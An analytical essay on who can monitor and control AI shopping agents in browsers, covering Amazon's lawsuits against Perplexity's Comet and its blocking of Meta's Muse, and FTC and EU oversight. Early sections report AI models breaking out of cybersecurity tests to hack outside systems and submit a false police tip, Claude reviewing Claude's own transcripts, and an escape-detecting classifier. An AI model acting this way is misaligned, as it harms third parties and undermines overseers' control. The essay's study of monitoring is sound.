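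These cases are only a rough guide to consumer browsers. In Anthropic's test, no user was waiting for a result, whereas Ana would probably spot a wrong order when the confirmation arrived. She would be less likely to notice a form her agent submitted along the way. A company also has less freedom to search its customers' sessions than its own tests.

### Does one owner make monitoring easier?

A company that makes both the browser and the agent can record Ana's request, the page, the click and the page's response together. When the agent is an extension, its developer has the request while another company controls the browser, and neither has to share what it knows. The case for a single owner is that a fuller record makes mistakes easier to find.

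However, a developer gets most of that record by running the agent. Anthropic found the false tip in its transcripts, the logs of what a model read, wrote and did, and it had these without owning a consumer browser. An extension's developer already has the user's request and the model's reasoning. Owning the browser would add some detail, such as whether the user took over halfway through.

A company can also have the records and still miss what is in them. Anthropic had searched for more serious incidents earlier in 2026, after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.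 Staff noticed that set in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million, so an automated reviewer was the only practical choice. But having Claude check Claude's transcripts carries the same risk as having one Gemini model check another.

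Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since that model was supposed to be using live web pages and the form was open to anyone.

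The company also decides what to report. Anthropic published these cases voluntarily, and without its notice the police would probably never have learned where the tip came from. But it left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems, and so gave fewer details. Outsiders can check the Philadelphia case against a second account because the police chose to speak, but they have to take Anthropic's word that the impact on an unnamed organisation was minimal.

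An outside tester with its own records doesn't depend on the developer in this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Because the institute also had the transcripts, it could publish a report on 4 August 2026 without waiting for Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

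If different companies own the browser and the agent, ordinary users could also get a second record of what the agent did. Chrome could keep a log on Ana's computer of every page an extension opened and every button it pressed, marked as the agent's actions and not hers. If the extension's developer had lost its transcript or didn't want to release it, Ana could show the shop the log. If Google also made the agent, the log would still help her, but both records would come from the same company.

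## Who can make an agent follow rules

Amazon's terms forbid other companies' agents in its store. To enforce that rule, Amazon has to recognise an agent and stop it from placing an order. Writing a rule, detecting a breach and stopping the action are separate powers, and a party can have one without the others.

Many sites write their rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, which lists by name the software that should stay away. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its list, one that fetches pages to answer users' questions and one that supports OpenAI's search engine. The file isn't legally binding, so a program can ignore it. It also can't single out an agent that sends the same user-agent string as Chrome.

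Suppose Ana sends an agent to buy a suit bag from a shop that bans agents. The table shows what each party could do about it.

| Party | Writing a rule | Detecting a breach | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Sets the terms Ana accepts when she opens an account | Has to guess, unless the agent identifies itself | Can block the visit, cancel the order or close her account |
| Agent developer | Decides which sites the agent may use | Has Ana's request and the agent's actions | Can stop sending the agent instructions |
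| Browser owner | Decides what software may do in the browser | Could log what an extension does, but wouldn't know every shop's terms | Can disable an extension or limit its access |
| Ana | Tells the agent what to do | Sees what the agent shows her | Can end the task |
| Court or regulator | Applies existing law to a company | Depends on complaints and on other parties' records | Can order a company to stop its agent |

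The developer can stop its agent most precisely, because it can set its servers to return no action on a particular shop's pages. This works for an extension in Chrome as well as for Perplexity's own browser, Comet. Amazon went to court to make Perplexity block its agent from Amazon's site in this way.

### Amazon's refusal

Amazon reportedly first asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, but began sending them again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), confirms that Amazon refused permission before and after Comet's release.

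The two companies mainly disagreed about Comet's user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet to send a string that showed when a customer had turned on the agent, which would have let Amazon block the agent and still admit the customer. Perplexity chose not to send one, which it could do because it owns the browser.

Amazon found another way to recognise Comet, at least for a while. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block, and the appeals court did not settle the question.

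Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October it sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop and accusing it of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks (Amazon, 2025). Amazon sued four days later.

### The March injunction

Amazon brought its case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking that dates from 1984, and a similar California law. To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, it had to prove that Perplexity:

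1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. took that information from a "protected computer", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out of its store while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney indicated at a hearing in March 2026 that the decision was close, then granted the order. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily met the $5,000 loss threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

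The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so Perplexity could appeal, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold until it had heard the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Why the appeals court lifted it

Three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Theirs was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith's reasoning for the panel runs as follows:

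1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. That means a person or a company.
2. Comet's agent is a tool, so the agent itself can't break this law.
3. To access a computer means to enter it, as the Supreme Court explained in 2021.
4. The user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back to it, but never contact Amazon's.
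5. The user is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent's help.

The second step doesn't clear Perplexity, because a company can use a tool to break into a computer. The case depended on the last two steps. For the fourth, Smith relied on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the agent did because Perplexity's servers directed it, though Amazon did not claim that those servers contacted its own. It also pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared the agent to "an efficient human shopper". Perplexity preferred to compare the agent to Safari, because no one thinks Apple has entered Amazon's computers when Safari fills in a customer's address at checkout.

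The judges did not adopt either comparison. They held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entering a server.

The ruling seems to depend on two facts, that the user's computer made the connection and that the user gave the instruction. The path the data takes can't fully explain the ruling, because a criminal who breaks into a company's network through Ana's laptop also never connects to that network directly, but nobody would say that Ana broke in. With Comet, Ana asked the agent to go shopping. The court mentions both facts in its opinion but doesn't say whether one would be enough.

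Each company also had an earlier case that supported its position. Power Ventures gathered people's social media contacts on one page. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Power's users had agreed to the messages, much as Comet's users agree to let it shop for them. But Smith noted that the judges in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and mostly discussed whether it had permission.

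Perplexity cited a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded what Facebook had already sent to users. A lower court found that this did not count as accessing Facebook's servers. Smith thought the case was an imperfect match too, because Comet's agent moves around the site while BrandTotal's extension only recorded data.

The panel had no clear precedent, so it relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, though companies can also sue under it. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for shopping with Comet.

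Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, but users had chosen to rely on the agent and might not blame Amazon for a worse experience. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The panel was assessing the evidence of harm to Amazon, not Comet's security in general.

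On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision (Yona, 2026). It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that the decision would "occupy the field" because there are so few other cases (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

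### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims, and they sent the case back to Chesney. Federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states don't have to follow the decision. Smith wrote that it does not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

The panel expressly left open claims under other laws, including tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them. So the ruling wouldn't protect the developer if Ana sued over the €95 suit bag.

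The decision also doesn't settle what happens when a developer has more control. Smith wrote that on different facts Perplexity might control the agent enough to count as entering Amazon's servers, but he didn't explain how much control that would take. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision as better law than Chesney's but warns that Perplexity might still face legal trouble. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman describes an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software's provider becomes the one who acts. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs as courts look for that line.

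This uncertainty could affect how developers design agents. If an agent asks Ana to approve each order, it should be easier to argue that she is the one acting, because she makes more of the decision. That argument would be harder if the agent chooses the shop, spends up to a monthly limit and reports afterwards. Developers might also worry that adding safety controls would count as controlling the agent, although blocking an agent from opening a site is hardly evidence that the developer entered it. These are guesses about future cases, since the opinion discusses neither design.

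### Terms of service

In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The terms are a contract between Amazon and each customer. If Ana breaks them by sending an agent, Amazon can refuse her order or close her account, and could in principle sue her.

A company has good reasons not to sue its own customers. The loss from one agent's visit is tiny, the lawsuit would be expensive, and the publicity would be bad. Amazon would rather act against Perplexity, but a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon would therefore have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly induced customers to break them.

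Amazon has since tried using its terms of service against two developers. On 20 September, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and that Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to Amazon then saw the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

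The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon also alleges that Perplexity misled the appeals court and that evidence from servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. If this allegation turns out to concern which computers contact Amazon, it could undermine the fourth step of the court's reasoning, because the panel limited its ruling to the facts in front of it.

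Amazon could block Muse without a court order because it had written the rule, recognised the agent and controlled the site. Amazon says its earlier block of Comet lasted less than a day. An agent's user can read in the terms of service what Amazon forbids, but Amazon still needs technical means to detect the agent.

Not every shop would want to block agents. Suppose a customer who shops in person brings in $100 a year, $40 from purchases and $60 from ads. If an agent does the same shopping and ignores the ads, the shop earns only the $40. If the shop blocks the agent, a share *s* of the customer's business goes elsewhere and the rest continues in person. Blocking pays if

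(1 − *s*) × $100 > $40

so the shop can lose up to 60% of this business before the block costs it money. A shop that earns $40 from purchases but only $5 from ads could afford to lose just 11%. The numbers are invented, and they leave out security and customer service. They do fit SiliconANGLE's suggestion that the lawsuit may really be about the tens of billions of dollars in advertising that Amazon could lose. Ana's small luggage shop, which sells no ads, has much less reason to turn her agent away.

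Goldman warns that if many sites used their terms of service to restrict visitors, people would have to check that they had permission before every visit or risk breaking a contract. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon, which has made its wishes so clear. Sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

### When the browser runs on the developer's servers

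Comet runs on the user's computer, but Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse works on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser. That machine is in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and the user can watch the browser at work. When Ana sends Muse to a shop, a computer run by Meta requests the pages. The fourth step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is therefore false for Muse.

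The conclusion may also change, depending on which fact matters most. If the key fact is whose computer makes the connection, Meta may be the one entering Amazon's servers, and Amazon has told it to stay out. Power Ventures would then be a much closer precedent than it was for Comet. If the key fact is who gives the instruction, Ana is still the one with access, and she is merely using a computer that Meta provides.

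Goldman cites two older cases that point in different directions. In one, the cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but Cablevision's machines did the work at the customers' request, as Meta's do for Muse. In the other, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG. Ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy scarce tickets. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG also passed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. A cloud browser also connects from its operator's addresses, although Meta may not be trying to hide anything.

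A court looking at how much Meta controls might consider who holds the customer's password as well as who typed the request. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and keep customers' login details. Meta says the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta's system can hold a password that the model never reads.

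Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon relied on its terms because Muse had no user-agent name to list in robots.txt and the CFAA was "gone". The CFAA may still apply to cloud browsers if Amazon can persuade a court that the August ruling covers only agents on a user's own computer.

The ruling may therefore favour agents that run locally. This is an inference, since the opinion doesn't discuss cloud browsers, and a later court could give more weight to the user's instruction. Cloud browsers are also easier for websites to recognise, so their developers may face more effective blocking as well as greater legal risk. A developer could move its agent to the user's computer to reduce both risks, but the agent would then stop when Ana closed her laptop.

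Any legal advantage would come from where the browser runs, not from who owns it. The ChatGPT and Claude extensions also work through the user's own computer, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably apply similarly to them.

### Whose permission should count

Amazon wants shops to decide which agents they deal with. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon also told reporters that agents skip its personalised pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account.

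The delivery comparison fits an agent that advertises a particular shop as part of its service. It fits less well when Ana tells her browser to order from a shop where she already has an account. Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant fits her case better, but a shop can turn away a human assistant too.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Publishers have a stake in the outcome because an agent with a subscriber's login can read and summarise articles without anyone seeing the ads. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, warns that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". This fairly describes their difficulty with agents like Comet for now, but it is too broad, since the court considered only two laws and one agent.

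Civil liberties groups mostly object to the use of criminal law. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, as the institute explains in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. EFF argues that the decision is right legally and technically, because users operate the tool. Perplexity warned in its brief that platforms could otherwise use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

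These objections are strong against the CFAA, which could turn a disagreement about shopping software into a federal crime. They are weaker against a shop that simply refuses an order or blocks a visit, which people expect businesses to be able to do. But Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and the larger a shop is, the more its refusal limits which agents are useful to people.

A shop's best argument is that it can't set different rules for agents, or investigate an order that went wrong, unless it can tell when an agent is present. Requiring agents to identify themselves would restrict them less than letting every shop ban them, but the result is the same if shops block every agent that complies. A legislature could require identification and also limit the reasons for which a dominant shop may refuse an agent, but a court applying a hacking law can't impose that compromise.

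### The US Federal Trade Commission

Amazon can sue to protect its store, but it has no duty to protect Ana from her own agent. In the United States, that job falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

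In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

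A subpoena gives the FTC a way to obtain records that otherwise only the developer would have, including records of incidents that no customer has noticed. It isn't a finding that the company has broken the law.

If a company promises that its agent always asks before paying, but the agent sometimes pays without asking, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, whether the agent runs in the company's own browser or someone else's. Without such a promise, the FTC would probably have to show that the practice was unfair. That is harder because the FTC would need evidence of substantial injury, and the company could reply that people can avoid the harm by checking their orders.

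The FTC also acts slowly compared with an agent. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, so it typically obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company violates that order. An order could require Anthropic or OpenAI to test its agents or keep better records, but the FTC wouldn't step in to cancel an individual purchase like Ana's suit bag.

### The European Commission

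The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, the kind that can do a wide range of tasks and that most agents rely on. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine the companies that provide them. The Next Web set out these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

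A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. Restricting a model could affect a large company much more than a fine would, because every agent that used the model in Europe might stop working.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. The plan to investigate does not show whether either company broke the law.

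Some lawyers think the Commission may have no power over these incidents, because the Act has an exemption for research. The Next Web described this argument in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have a better case when an agent in Ana's browser causes harm than when a company's internal test goes wrong, because a product that people already use is clearly past the research stage.

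### Whether these powers reach browser owners

Owning a browser does not bring a company under either regulator's powers. The FTC can act against Google, Perplexity or Opera for misleading users about an agent because its ban covers most businesses. The Commission's powers under the AI Act cover Google because Google provides Gemini. If another company built a browser around a licensed model, these powers would generally apply to the model's provider, not the browser company.

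The EU's Digital Markets Act covers browsers, including Chrome, but its duties are meant to protect competition and users' choice of services. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't impose any duties on browser owners. Perplexity owned the browser in that case, but the court still considered who had entered Amazon's computers.

Google can therefore disable a rival's agent in Chrome, but none of these laws specifically requires it to act when that agent breaks a shop's terms. Google could also make Chrome notify websites when an extension is controlling the page, which is the information Amazon wanted from Comet. A law requiring browser owners to send this notice would cover most agents on people's own computers at once. It would need to apply equally to Gemini. Otherwise, Amazon could block ChatGPT and Claude while Google's own agent kept shopping as Ana.
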